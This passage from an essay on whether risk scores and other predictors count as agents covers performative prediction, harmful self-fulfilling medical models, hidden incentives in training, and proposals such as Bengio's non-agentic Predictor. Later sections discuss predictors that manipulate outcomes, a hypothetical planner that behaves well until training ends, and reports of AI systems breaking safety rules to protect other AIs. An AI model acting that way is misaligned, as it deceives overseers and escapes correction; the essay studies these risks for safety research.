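Premise 4 applies the causal test. Suppose a software error cancels a patient's next nursing check whenever the displayed risk is above 0.15. High scores now cause harm, but the formula still returns 0.20 for the same readings and the alarm still sounds. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the general point that systems trained on labelled examples, once in use, operate as if their answers had no effect on the outcome, even if they do.

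The premise that a fixed rule disqualifies a system from being an agent is the most open to dispute. Kenton and colleagues generally deny that a frozen policy is an agent. Butlin, however, counts an output as an action if it results from a learning process that was sensitive to effects, so a program that learned this way remains an agent after engineers switch its learning off. If Butlin is right, a system with a fixed rule can be an agent, but the ward score still would not be one, because its coefficients did not come from that kind of learning.

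### Output and action

One objection is that producing a number is itself an act, because people behave differently as a result. The ward score would then be an agent under Floridi and Sanders's definition, which covers any system that produces an effect on its environment. They accept that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier replies in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that calling something an agent in this sense explains nothing that calling it a cause or a force would not.

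The objection becomes more serious when we consider people who only talk. A consultant might advise the ward by telephone from another city after hearing the same three readings that the score receives. Nobody doubts that she is an agent, even though she never touches a patient, cannot place an order and produces only words, sometimes only a number.

The score's lack of an actuator is a popular explanation for why it is not an agent, but the consultant's case rules this out because she has no actuator on this ward either. Dung holds that a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it merely presents information on which a human then acts, and her telephone calls fit that description quite well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give more credit to influence that passes through other people, and rank an intermediate level of it equal to limited direct control over physical things. For them, a medical AI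 that suggests diagnoses to a physician differs in degree of efficacy from one that administers treatment through connected devices.

Unlike the score, the consultant chooses her words to get the nurse to act. She can say "0.20", "about one in five", or "go and see him now", depending on which she expects to work. If she learns that the night staff ignore any figure below 0.25, she stops giving figures. If the patient gets worse because nobody came, she will consider the call a failure even if her estimate was exactly right.

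The consultant can also decline to answer. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes agents as systems that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but it is not up to the program AlphaFold whether it predicts the shapes of proteins. By the same standard, answering is up to the consultant but not the ward score. A programmer could make the score withhold its number when the lactate result is more than a day old, but that would only add another fixed rule. The standard is demanding, since van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also deny that exploring is up to a Mars rover.

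Connecting the formula to an actuator would make it only about as much of an agent as a thermostat. If the hospital connected it to a pump that gives fluid whenever the risk exceeds 0.15, the device would have more direct physical power than the consultant. But it still would not compare options, and it would keep pumping even if the fluid began to do harm.

### Accuracy as a goal

One could also object that the score aims at accurate estimates, even if it does not aim at healthy patients. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has such an aim, but thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. The objection therefore depends on whether the ward score is more like the calculator or the language model.

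Saying that the ward score aims at accuracy is useful only if it helps an observer predict something that they could not get from the formula. Anyone with a pocket calculator can use the formula to work out the exact score in a minute. Nobody can work through the billions of parameters in a large language model by hand, but an observer who assumes that the model will continue a text accurately can still predict that a French recipe will go on in French and probably mention an oven.

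We should therefore look at cases where the two predictions differ. Suppose nursing improves, and only 10 in 100 patients with readings of 100, 20 and 2 now deteriorate. A system that aimed at accuracy and had access to these results would move its estimate towards 0.10, but the ward score still returns 0.20. Assuming that the score aims at accuracy adds nothing to our predictions of its output when it is accurate, and makes them wrong when it is not. A language model with fixed parameters would also fail to reflect many changes in the world, but it can adjust within a single text, for instance by using an invented word correctly after it has been introduced.

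Scores with many more inputs are a little harder to judge. Nobody could easily work out eCARTv5's output by hand, and a nurse might say it is looking for patients in trouble. But its rule would also stay the same after the improvement in nursing, until somebody refitted it. The nurse's description is a convenient summary of what the designers built it to do.

Butlin's distinction between functions and goals explains why it seems natural to talk about the ward score's aims. A heart can work well or badly, because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped blood, but a heart is not an agent. Butlin argues that learning can give parts of a system functions in a similar way. The score's coefficients were selected because they fitted past outcomes well, so their function is to estimate risk. If the laboratory starts sending lactate in the wrong units, staff can say that the score has gone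 wrong without supposing that it has a goal.

### The score together with its training

The risk score's coefficients changed during fitting, and Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, so perhaps the score together with its training is also an agent.

By their test, a risk score and the procedure that fits it can probably count together as a simple agent whose goal is to fit the records, because the procedure adapts to a change in what its outputs achieve. If statisticians changed the measure of success, for instance by counting a missed deterioration ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the procedure would produce coefficients that give higher risks.

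The goal and adaptation involved in fitting a risk score do not make the score itself an agent. The patients in the records have already recovered or deteriorated, so the goal of fitting is not to help anyone on the ward. The adaptation ends when the fitting ends, and the hospital installs only the resulting formula. Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a frame of reference, and that frame has to stay the same throughout the argument. Using training to show that the ward score is an agent changes the frame, because it attributes a larger system's adaptation to a smaller one. If the hospital refits the score every January, the system that adapts over the years includes the staff who choose the records, who were already agents.

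The formula might still seem to be an agent in its own right because it was produced by learning. As Butlin presents Fred Dretske's philosophical theory, an output is an action if it comes from an internal state that tracks some feature of the environment, and the system learned to respond this way partly because the state tracks that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. Butlin points out that AlexNet does too, since training linked the activity that pictures of pandas produce in it to the label "panda". The ward score arguably also meets them, with the log-odds as its internal state.

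Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak because they don't distinguish between two kinds of learning. In supervised learning, which produced both AlexNet and the ward score, the program receives the correct answer for each example. Logistic regression adjusts the coefficients for each past patient in proportion to y − p, the recorded outcome minus the estimated risk. If the formula gave 0.20 and the patient deteriorated, the error is 0.80, and the adjustment raises the estimated risk for similar readings. The formula's output doesn't affect which patient comes next in the file.

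Reinforcement learning works differently. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the game score. After each move it corrects its estimate of that move's value by an amount proportional to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward and Q(s, a) is the old estimate of the value of move a in situation s. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the situation that followed, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a move earns no points but leads to a situation in which the best move is worth 10. If the old estimate was 4 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the program raises its estimate of the move. Because the next situation depends on the move, DQN can learn to choose moves for what they make possible later. For Butlin, learning to do this is what makes a system an agent. The ward score could not learn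 this from old records, because its outputs had no effect on what came next.

Butlin applies the same standard to a second program that could be trained, by supervised learning, to copy the recorded moves of a program like DQN. The two might play identically, but Butlin would count only the original as an agent, because only its moves came from learning about their effects. Anyone who judges agency by behaviour, as Dennett does, will find this hard to accept. The ward score is an easier case, because neither its behaviour nor its history resembles an agent's.

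### Narrow agents and general predictors

A system can be an agent even if it does only one thing, so narrowness doesn't explain why the ward score is not an agent. DQN was also very narrow. Engineers trained it separately on each game, and it lost the ability to play one game when they trained it on another. A chess program may only be able to play chess, but it selects moves by where they lead and changes course when its opponent blocks a plan. Impressive performance doesn't determine whether a system is an agent either. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as an artificial agent that could make entirely novel moves. But they note that people don't usually consider AlphaFold an agent, because it only makes predictions.

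Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality and goal complexity as separate dimensions of agency, so a narrow system may be less of an agent than a general one. It can still be an agent, though, whereas a system with no goal cannot. Their examples of existing agentic systems include AlphaGo, which plays only Go.

A system could also be very general without choosing any actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Predictor" that would estimate the probability that almost any statement in ordinary language is true, given the available evidence. It could forecast what an ambitious politician will do next, or what would follow from closing a bridge, without choosing whether to close it. The paper distinguishes between predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to cause those consequences. Separate,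 inspectable code would supply any agency the wider system needed. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic program proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the likely results, and another layer of code would compare them with safety limits before allowing the installation.

It is easier to build an agent around a general predictor than a narrow one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a simple method of taking whatever action the model predicts a capable agent would take. A hospital could use a general predictor to predict what an expert nurse would do next, and a few lines of scaffold could carry out that action. Agents built this way may be systematically wrong about the effects of their own actions. The method doesn't work with the ward score because the score outputs only the chance of deterioration within 24 hours.

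### Goals inside large predictors

Some researchers worry that a large predictor could acquire goals without anybody adding them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things a large language model might be internally, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. A pure predictor, in the paper's sense, makes each output the best prediction it can, whereas an agent that cared about long-run accuracy might give a worse answer now to make later predictions easier.

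Bengio and colleagues describe two ways such goals could arise. Language models learn to imitate text written by people, and may also come to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then often train the models further on human ratings, which rewards answers for their effects on the raters. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this did not seem to serve any goal a user had given them.

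The Predictor's design is meant to block both routes. Its training data would present human statements as evidence about who said what, and its training would never reward a prediction for its effects. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few possible models would do this by chance. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous models among those with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million. The proof doesn't establish that either number is small in practice. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that both are, but they acknowledge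 that training could favour dangerous models by accident.

These worries barely apply to the ward score. It was trained only on three readings and an outcome for each patient, so it had no human text to imitate, and nobody rewarded it for its effects. It is also too simple to contain a hidden goal. Every possible version of the score consists of four numbers and turns a weighted sum of three readings into a probability. No version can store anything about the previous patient, or underestimate risk only on days when that would serve some purpose.

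Bad coefficients could still serve somebody's interests. If the weight on lactate were too small, fewer patients would set off the alarm and more intensive care beds might stay free. But that benefit would be either a coincidence or the doing of whoever chose the weight.

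## Predictions that change what they predict

The ward score has no goals, but it can change what happens to patients once people act on it. Similarly, if a bank's risk score gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, the bank may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Traffic forecasts, which affect the routes drivers take, are another of their examples.

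Performative scores have two features that people associate with agents. They affect the world, and if somebody refits them regularly, their behaviour changes in response to those effects. But a score can have both features even when no component compares the results that different outputs would have.

### The retraining cycle

Statisticians usually assume that the mix of cases stays the same whichever model is used. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. For the ward score, θ is the score's four numbers, and D(θ) is the distribution of readings and outcomes the hospital would record while using that version.

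A model is stable if it is the best possible fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ*)

The loss measures prediction error, for example as the squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorated, 0 if not). Refitting a stable model on new records gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting, each time on data from the previous version, converges to a single stable model if

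ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the loss function's smallest curvature around its minimum, and β is the fastest the loss function's slope can change. Roughly, refitting converges if a small change in the model causes an even smaller change in the best fit to the new data.

Suppose a group of patients with identical readings has a 0.40 risk of deteriorating without early treatment and a 0.10 risk with it, and each refit sets the group's score to the share who deteriorated in the past year. If the share of these patients whom nurses treat early equals the score, so that they treat 40% at a score of 0.40, the observed risk is 0.40 − 0.30 × score. Starting at 0.40, the score moves to 0.28, 0.316 and 0.305 over three refits and eventually settles near 0.308. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1, and here it is 0.30.

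The Stage 1 alarm triggers early treatment for every patient in the group if the score is above 0.15, and for none if it is below.

| Year | Score | Alarm | Share who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Sounds, and patients get treatment | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | Silent, and patients get no early treatment | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Sounds, and patients get treatment | 0.10 |

This cycle never ends because no score is stable. Any score above 0.15 leads to an observed risk of 0.10, and any score below 0.15 leads to 0.40. The convergence theorem does not apply because even the smallest move across 0.15 changes the observed risk by 0.30, so no finite ε bounds the response.

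*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from several earlier rounds, rather than only the latest, converges for a broader class of problems. This can't produce a stable score where none exists, but it would change the hospital's cycle. If the hospital averaged all its years equally, the score would drift towards 0.15 and the alarm would be silent in only about one year out of six.

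Nothing in the system steers the alternation, though someone who saw only the alarm's log might suspect a plan. Refitting does not favour good effects either. If the early treatment were harmful, raising the risk from 0.10 to 0.40, a score of 0.40 would be stable, because the alarm would trigger the treatment every year and the records would match the score. Refitting would therefore keep a harmful alarm on, although it turns off a helpful one. It does adapt to the alarm's effects, as Kenton and colleagues' causal test requires, but at most to match last year's records.

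### Accurate models that harm patients

A harmful score can look accurate even if nobody refits it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help more.

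Some invented figures show why the centre might not notice. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and that with treatment 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 20%. This change raises the model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model separates the groups better because the patients it marked as likely to die are now dying more often.

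Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting, where it uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. There, if the treatment helps all patients and doctors reserve it for those with a good prognosis, the AUC can't fall. This holds however well the model did on historical data, so a successful validation study would not rule out the harm. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

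The ward alarm has the reverse problem. Before the hospital refits anything, the alarm cuts deteriorations in the high-risk group from 40% to 10%. If a second group always had a rate of 10%, the score no longer separates the two groups, and its AUC falls to 0.5. Staff who monitored only accuracy might withdraw an alarm that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn about this mistake too.

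Calibration is no better as a safeguard. If a model is calibrated, 40 in 100 patients with a score of 0.40 deteriorate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has made no difference to outcomes, because for each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect. They recommend trials that give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and then compare patients' outcomes. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, much as the outcome model at Stage 3 is supposed to do.

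Withholding treatment also prevents staff from discovering that a prediction has become wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO technology later improved enough to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prophecy can be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome, if the patient would have died anyway and the prediction affected only how they died. Counting deaths can't distinguish these patients from those whom treatment would have saved, because both groups die as predicted.

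*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. If the hospital gave no weight to any year in which the alarm led to treatment, the score would stay at 0.40 and the ward's cycle would end, but the hospital would have fewer records to learn from.

### Influence and selection for influence

When statisticians refit the ward score, they look for the number that best matches existing records. This method does not favor a score for having changed those records. If they instead tried several scores on real wards and kept whichever was most accurate in use, a score that made its own patients easier to predict would have an advantage. The procedure would then be selecting scores partly for their influence.

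In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the two procedures give different answers. With one choice of numbers, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5), so a higher forecast makes the coin more biased. Repeated refitting settles on a forecast of 0.625, which matches the true chance. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 0.667, even though the true chance is then only 0.633. This exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), refitting can settle on the model with the highest error in use.

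Suppose the hospital runs three versions of the score for the group whose risk is 0.40 untreated and 0.10 treated. The version that shows 0.40 sets off the alarm and has an average squared error of 0.18. The version that shows 0.10 leaves the alarm silent and has an error of 0.33. A version that shows 0.16 matches neither the treated nor the untreated risk, but it has the lowest error, about 0.09, because it is just high enough to set off the alarm and get patients treated. If the hospital copied the most accurate version to every ward, it would unintentionally be choosing a score for its effect on patients.

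The effect is good in this case, but it can be harmful in others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The most accurate prediction for these patients is exactly 70%. It is 20 points too low, but any higher prediction would bring extra care and be more than 50 points too high. The most accurate predictor therefore leads to more deaths than one that predicts a higher risk.

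This kind of selection would bring a score closer to being an agent by Butlin's standard, even if its formula were identical to one that statisticians had fitted in the usual way.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigated whether a training method could accidentally select for influence. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a program's performance, revealed if the program would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the program actually does it. For instance, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers with unusual tastes. That incentive may be present but remain hidden from a program whose training ignores how its recommendations change the readership.

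In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so zero was normally the best guess for both. But whenever it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. The program could therefore accept a larger error at one step to get a smaller error at the next. Programs that learned by gradient descent, which makes small corrections to reduce the current error, almost never did this.

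Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess too high. The measure of accuracy had not changed, but population-based training compared programs after their earlier guesses had taken effect, so it could favour those that had made their own task easier.

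In a second test, programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by a full point. The programs were meant to consider only the immediate reward, and therefore to defect. Population-based training often led to cooperation instead. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move, did so even with no outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Programs tended to repeat their moves, so a program that was cooperating had usually cooperated in the previous round too and was receiving the benefit. Its value estimates then credited that benefit to the current move.

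The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program benefits from its earlier actions. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near-ordinary levels in both tests, although programs in small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing an article increases interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that selection can amplify such shifts, but does not measure how large they are in real news services.

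Hudson's later work lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes. It might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or face a selection pressure such as population-based training or economic competition. It might also generalise badly from historical data to a setting where it has influence, or be trained without gradients.

Asking for a separate prediction for each possible action is not enough to solve this problem. In the intensive care example, a predictor could give an accurate 90% risk without extra care and a false, higher risk with it. Doctors would then withhold the care, so nobody would test the false figure.

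Hudson's solution is to score each predictor on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. An outcome that is easier to predict then raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so no predictor gains by bringing it about. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then pick the best action and that honest predictions are an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own prediction. In small experiments, training models this way also removed manipulation they had already learned. The main proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities, which a hospital's models probably would not.

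### Training without feedback from consequences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper suggests asking the AI about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. The ward score would then always report the untreated risk of 0.40. That number is useful, but the hospital couldn't check it against the outcomes of treated patients.

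Bengio and colleagues proposed the Predictor in 2026 as the central component of a later version of this design. They want it to be able to forecast the effects of its own published answers, but they forbid developers to use those effects to decide which Predictor to keep. They call this consequence-invariant training. Developers fix the data before a training run starts. They may not reward the Predictor for anything that happens after its release, or choose between saved versions by how accurate each is in use. The hospital that copied the most accurate score from ward to ward would break this rule.

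The rule lets developers add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run as ordinary records, so it seems to allow the yearly refitting that caused the ward's alarm to cycle. It prohibits selecting a predictor for its influence, but a predictor can have a great deal of influence without being selected for it.

Separate code decides which number to publish. Ideally, a published probability q should still be correct after people have reacted to it:

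q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimated probability that y will happen in circumstances x, and "do" means that the system publishes q. No number meets this condition for the ward's alarm. If the treatment were harmful, both 0.10 and 0.40 would meet it. Bengio and colleagues would have the code choose between such numbers by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which one leads to less harm. If no number meets the condition, the code can publish one that comes closest.

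Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely beforehand and differ only in their labels, swapping the labels should make no difference to training. In their example, a marker starts at zero and moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction can affect which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry must treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't pull the marker towards +5 from both sides. They acknowledge that it could still pull the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

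Fixed data do not rule out hidden goals, so the safety argument still depends on how unlikely a Predictor is to make the many coordinated errors needed for serious harm. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). This calculation is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. In practice the errors could be closely linked, since one mistaken belief about what harms people could cause thousands of them.

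The argument also depends on nobody having chosen the data or the starting assumptions to bring about a particular outcome. Even then, it covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of any agent that developers build around it. Bengio and colleagues concede that the symmetry requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but on a hospital ward this may leave a patient untreated.

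The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that training on fixed data is not enough to stop a predictor from influencing what it predicts. A sufficiently capable predictor would know that people will act on its predictions after release. It would also have become capable by making many internal choices, such as which inputs to examine, in whatever way improved its accuracy. The post argues that the predictor would naturally use any new ability for the same purpose, including the ability to manipulate people. The post presents this as a default expectation, not a proof.

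A commenter replied that gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so any planning would be clumsy at first. An early planner would sometimes distort a prediction to influence events, which would raise its error, and training would then weaken the planning. The commenter added that a model could just as well behave perfectly in training and then crash or display a picture of a paperclip after release, so there needs to be a reason to expect planning in particular. The author answered that a planner might make ordinary predictions until it was clever enough to recognise when training was over. Its error would then never rise, and training would not penalise the planning.

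Bengio and colleagues accept that training could produce such a planner, but they rely on planners being rare among models with similar training error. The objection is that if planning is one of the main ways for a model to become very accurate, planners could be common among the models with the lowest error, even if they are extremely rare among models in general. A Predictor with no error would give the honest answer to every question it could receive, including questions about harm, but real training stops before error reaches zero.

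## Which components turn predictors into an agent

Engineers can put a goal, a list of options and a way of choosing around models that only predict, as the hospital does at Stage 3. The models themselves need not change or develop goals by accident. But some additions make a system larger without bringing it closer to being an agent.

Adding more predictors does not produce an agent. At Stage 2, the screen might show a 0.35 chance of a bacterial infection and a 0.10 chance of kidney injury beside the ward score's 0.20. Even with ten more models, the screen would show no actions to take, no prediction of what would happen if a nurse gave fluids, and no ranking of possible futures. Since no model receives anything from the others, the reasons for denying that the ward score is an agent apply to the whole set.

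A system can contain parts called "agents" and still have no component that chooses an action. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025) combines a model that predicts deaths among heart failure patients with an analysis of what treatments and errors cost, and adds four language-model "agents". One explains how certain the prediction is for a particular patient, another explains the costs, and a third suggests tests that could make the prediction more certain. The agents work from a prompt alone and call no outside tools. The system has something close to an objective, since it counts costs, but no component selects or orders a treatment.

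### A decision at Stage 3

To keep the sums short, suppose the Stage 3 system has three options for the patient at 0.20: watching, giving fluids, or a transfer to intensive care. The outcome model estimates the risk of deterioration under each. The objective is to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = 100 × predicted risk + cost

The cost stands for a treatment's side effects and the staff time and beds it uses. Multiplying the risk by 100 means the hospital will accept one unit of cost to lower the risk by one percentage point.

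| Option | Predicted risk | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 0.20 | 0 | 20 |
| Fluids | 0.14 | 1 | 15 |
| Intensive care | 0.08 | 8 | 16 |

The controller picks the smallest loss, and the actuator places an order for fluids.

The system can only evaluate and choose options that are on its list. Even if antibiotics would have brought the risk down to 0.05, it can't order them unless somebody has added them.

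The ward score supplies only the 0.20 risk for watching, and even that assumes that past patients with these readings got no early treatment. The other two risks have to come from the outcome model. Predicting the patient's readings after each treatment and entering them into the ward score could give misleading risks. For example, the sedative would lower this patient's score to 0.13 by slowing the breathing. With a penalty of 1 for using it, its loss would be about 14, and the controller would choose it over fluids despite the danger. This mistake does little damage while the score only informs a doctor, but it becomes dangerous once a controller selects treatments to lower the score.

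The objective determines which predicted result is best. Intensive care leads to the lowest risk, so a system that ignored costs would send this patient there. If the hospital opened more beds and cut the cost of intensive care from 8 to 6, the loss for intensive care would fall to 14 and the system would choose it at the next decision, without any new experience. In Dung's terms, adjusting in this way shows a high level of goal-directedness. With the Stage 1 alarm, a person would have to work out a new threshold after such a change.

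The controller can be a single line of code that finds the smallest of three numbers. It is probably the least sophisticated part of the system, but without it the table would only be advice. An agent does not need an actuator, as the consultant on the telephone shows, but here the actuator puts the selection into effect without involving a person, who might have noticed that an order for a sedative made no sense.

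Feedback turns a single choice into a continuing process. Suppose that an hour after the fluids, the patient's readings are 90, 18 and 1.5. The ward score is now 0.14, so watching has a loss of 14. Because giving fluids adds to the loss, a second bag is worthwhile only if it would bring the risk below 0.13. If it would not, the system stops ordering fluids, because the patient has partly reached the state it was trying to bring about.

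### What the system can adapt to

Suppose fluids stop working for patients like this one. If the outcome model registers the change, the predicted risk with fluids rises to 0.20 and their loss to 21. Intensive care, at 16, is now the best option, and the system orders it. The switch comes as soon as the predicted risk with fluids passes 0.15. (That this is also the alarm's threshold is a coincidence.)

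At Stage 3 the outcome model can register a change if it already has an input for it, such as a field in the record that shows the patient has had fluids and did not respond. Otherwise, staff have to notice the problem and enter a new estimate. The system does not revise its own estimates before Stage 4.

If neither happens, the system carries on as before. Suppose a supplier delivers a faulty batch of fluid and nobody records it. The outcome model still predicts 0.14, the table still shows a loss of 15, and the system orders fluids although their true loss is 21. An hour later the readings are still 100, 20 and 2. A model that treats every assessment as a new patient will predict 0.14 again, and the system will order a second bag, and then a third. The results of the treatment do feed back into the system, but as three readings from which the outcome model makes the same prediction each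 time.

The system can adapt only to changes that reach the component that compares options. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a similar point in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They divide an agent into an internal representation of the world and a process that selects actions, then compare two chess programs that pursue the same goal in the same world. One program stores positions it has encountered, with the move that worked best in each. More data improves it, but more computing time does not, because it only looks up moves. The other uses a fixed chess engine that plays out possible continuations. More computing time helps this program, but new data can't improve its representation.

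By most of the accounts discussed earlier, the Stage 3 system has some claim to be an agent, because it selects among options by their predicted effects, which the ward score does not do. Kenton and colleagues would still not count it as an agent by itself, because someone outside the system has to supply the new estimate when fluids stop working. The system partly meets Miehling and colleagues' checklist, since it has an outcome model, but how it can adapt depends on what that model can take as input.

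### AlphaGo

The hospital's numbers are invented, but DeepMind published measurements for AlphaGo, a real program that joins predictors in much the same way. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's two main neural networks, which are both predictors.

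The first, the policy network, estimates how likely a strong human player is to make each legal move. It learned from about 30 million positions in strong players' games on an online server. On positions outside its training data, the move it rated most likely matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

The second, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position, so it is rather like a risk score for Go. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on games played by a version of the policy network that had improved by playing against earlier copies of itself. They used one position from each of 30 million games, so that no two positions shared the same game's result.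 The error was then almost the same on the training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

Neither network looks ahead. AlphaGo's search does this by playing out many imagined continuations from the current position. At each step it follows the move with the largest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result so far of continuations that began with this move, P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. Suppose two moves have the same Q, but one has a P of 0.4 and seven tries, while the other has a P of 0.1 and none. Their bonuses are in the ratio 0.05 to 0.10, so the search tries the second move next. When a continuation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game played from there to the end. It then updates Q for every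 move along the way. When time runs out, it plays the move that the search has tried most often.

The rules of Go correspond to the outcome model in the hospital example, since they determine which position follows from each move. Winning is the objective, and the search is the controller. The policy network narrows the options, and the value network means the search doesn't have to follow every line to the end.

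Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by running versions with some parts missing. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning 79% of games.

| Parts in use | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and fast games | Yes | 2,890 |
| Policy network and fast games | Yes | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | Yes | 2,177 |
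| Value network and fast games | Yes | 2,077 |
| Value network only | Yes | 1,655 |
| Policy network only | No | 1,517 |
| Fast games only | Yes | 1,457 |

(Versions without the policy network used a much simpler pattern-matching rule to suggest moves.)

AlphaGo's strength came from combining its policy network with search. The policy network alone was 1,373 Elo points weaker than the full program, and a search that relied only on fast simulated games was slightly weaker than the policy network alone. A stronger policy network was also not always a better component. The self-improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the original, which was trained to predict human moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players consider a wider range of promising moves.

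These ratings measure playing strength, not agency. The policy network can play a whole game without search by always making the move it rates most probable, but it learned those moves by copying people, and it doesn't compare results. With search, AlphaGo chooses a move based on where it leads. In the earlier case where the player with less territory wins, the fast games would start to favour different moves once engineers changed the code that scores finished games. The two networks would not change, and because the value network supplies half of each evaluation, AlphaGo would adapt only partly. The hospital system has the same limitation when fluids stop working.

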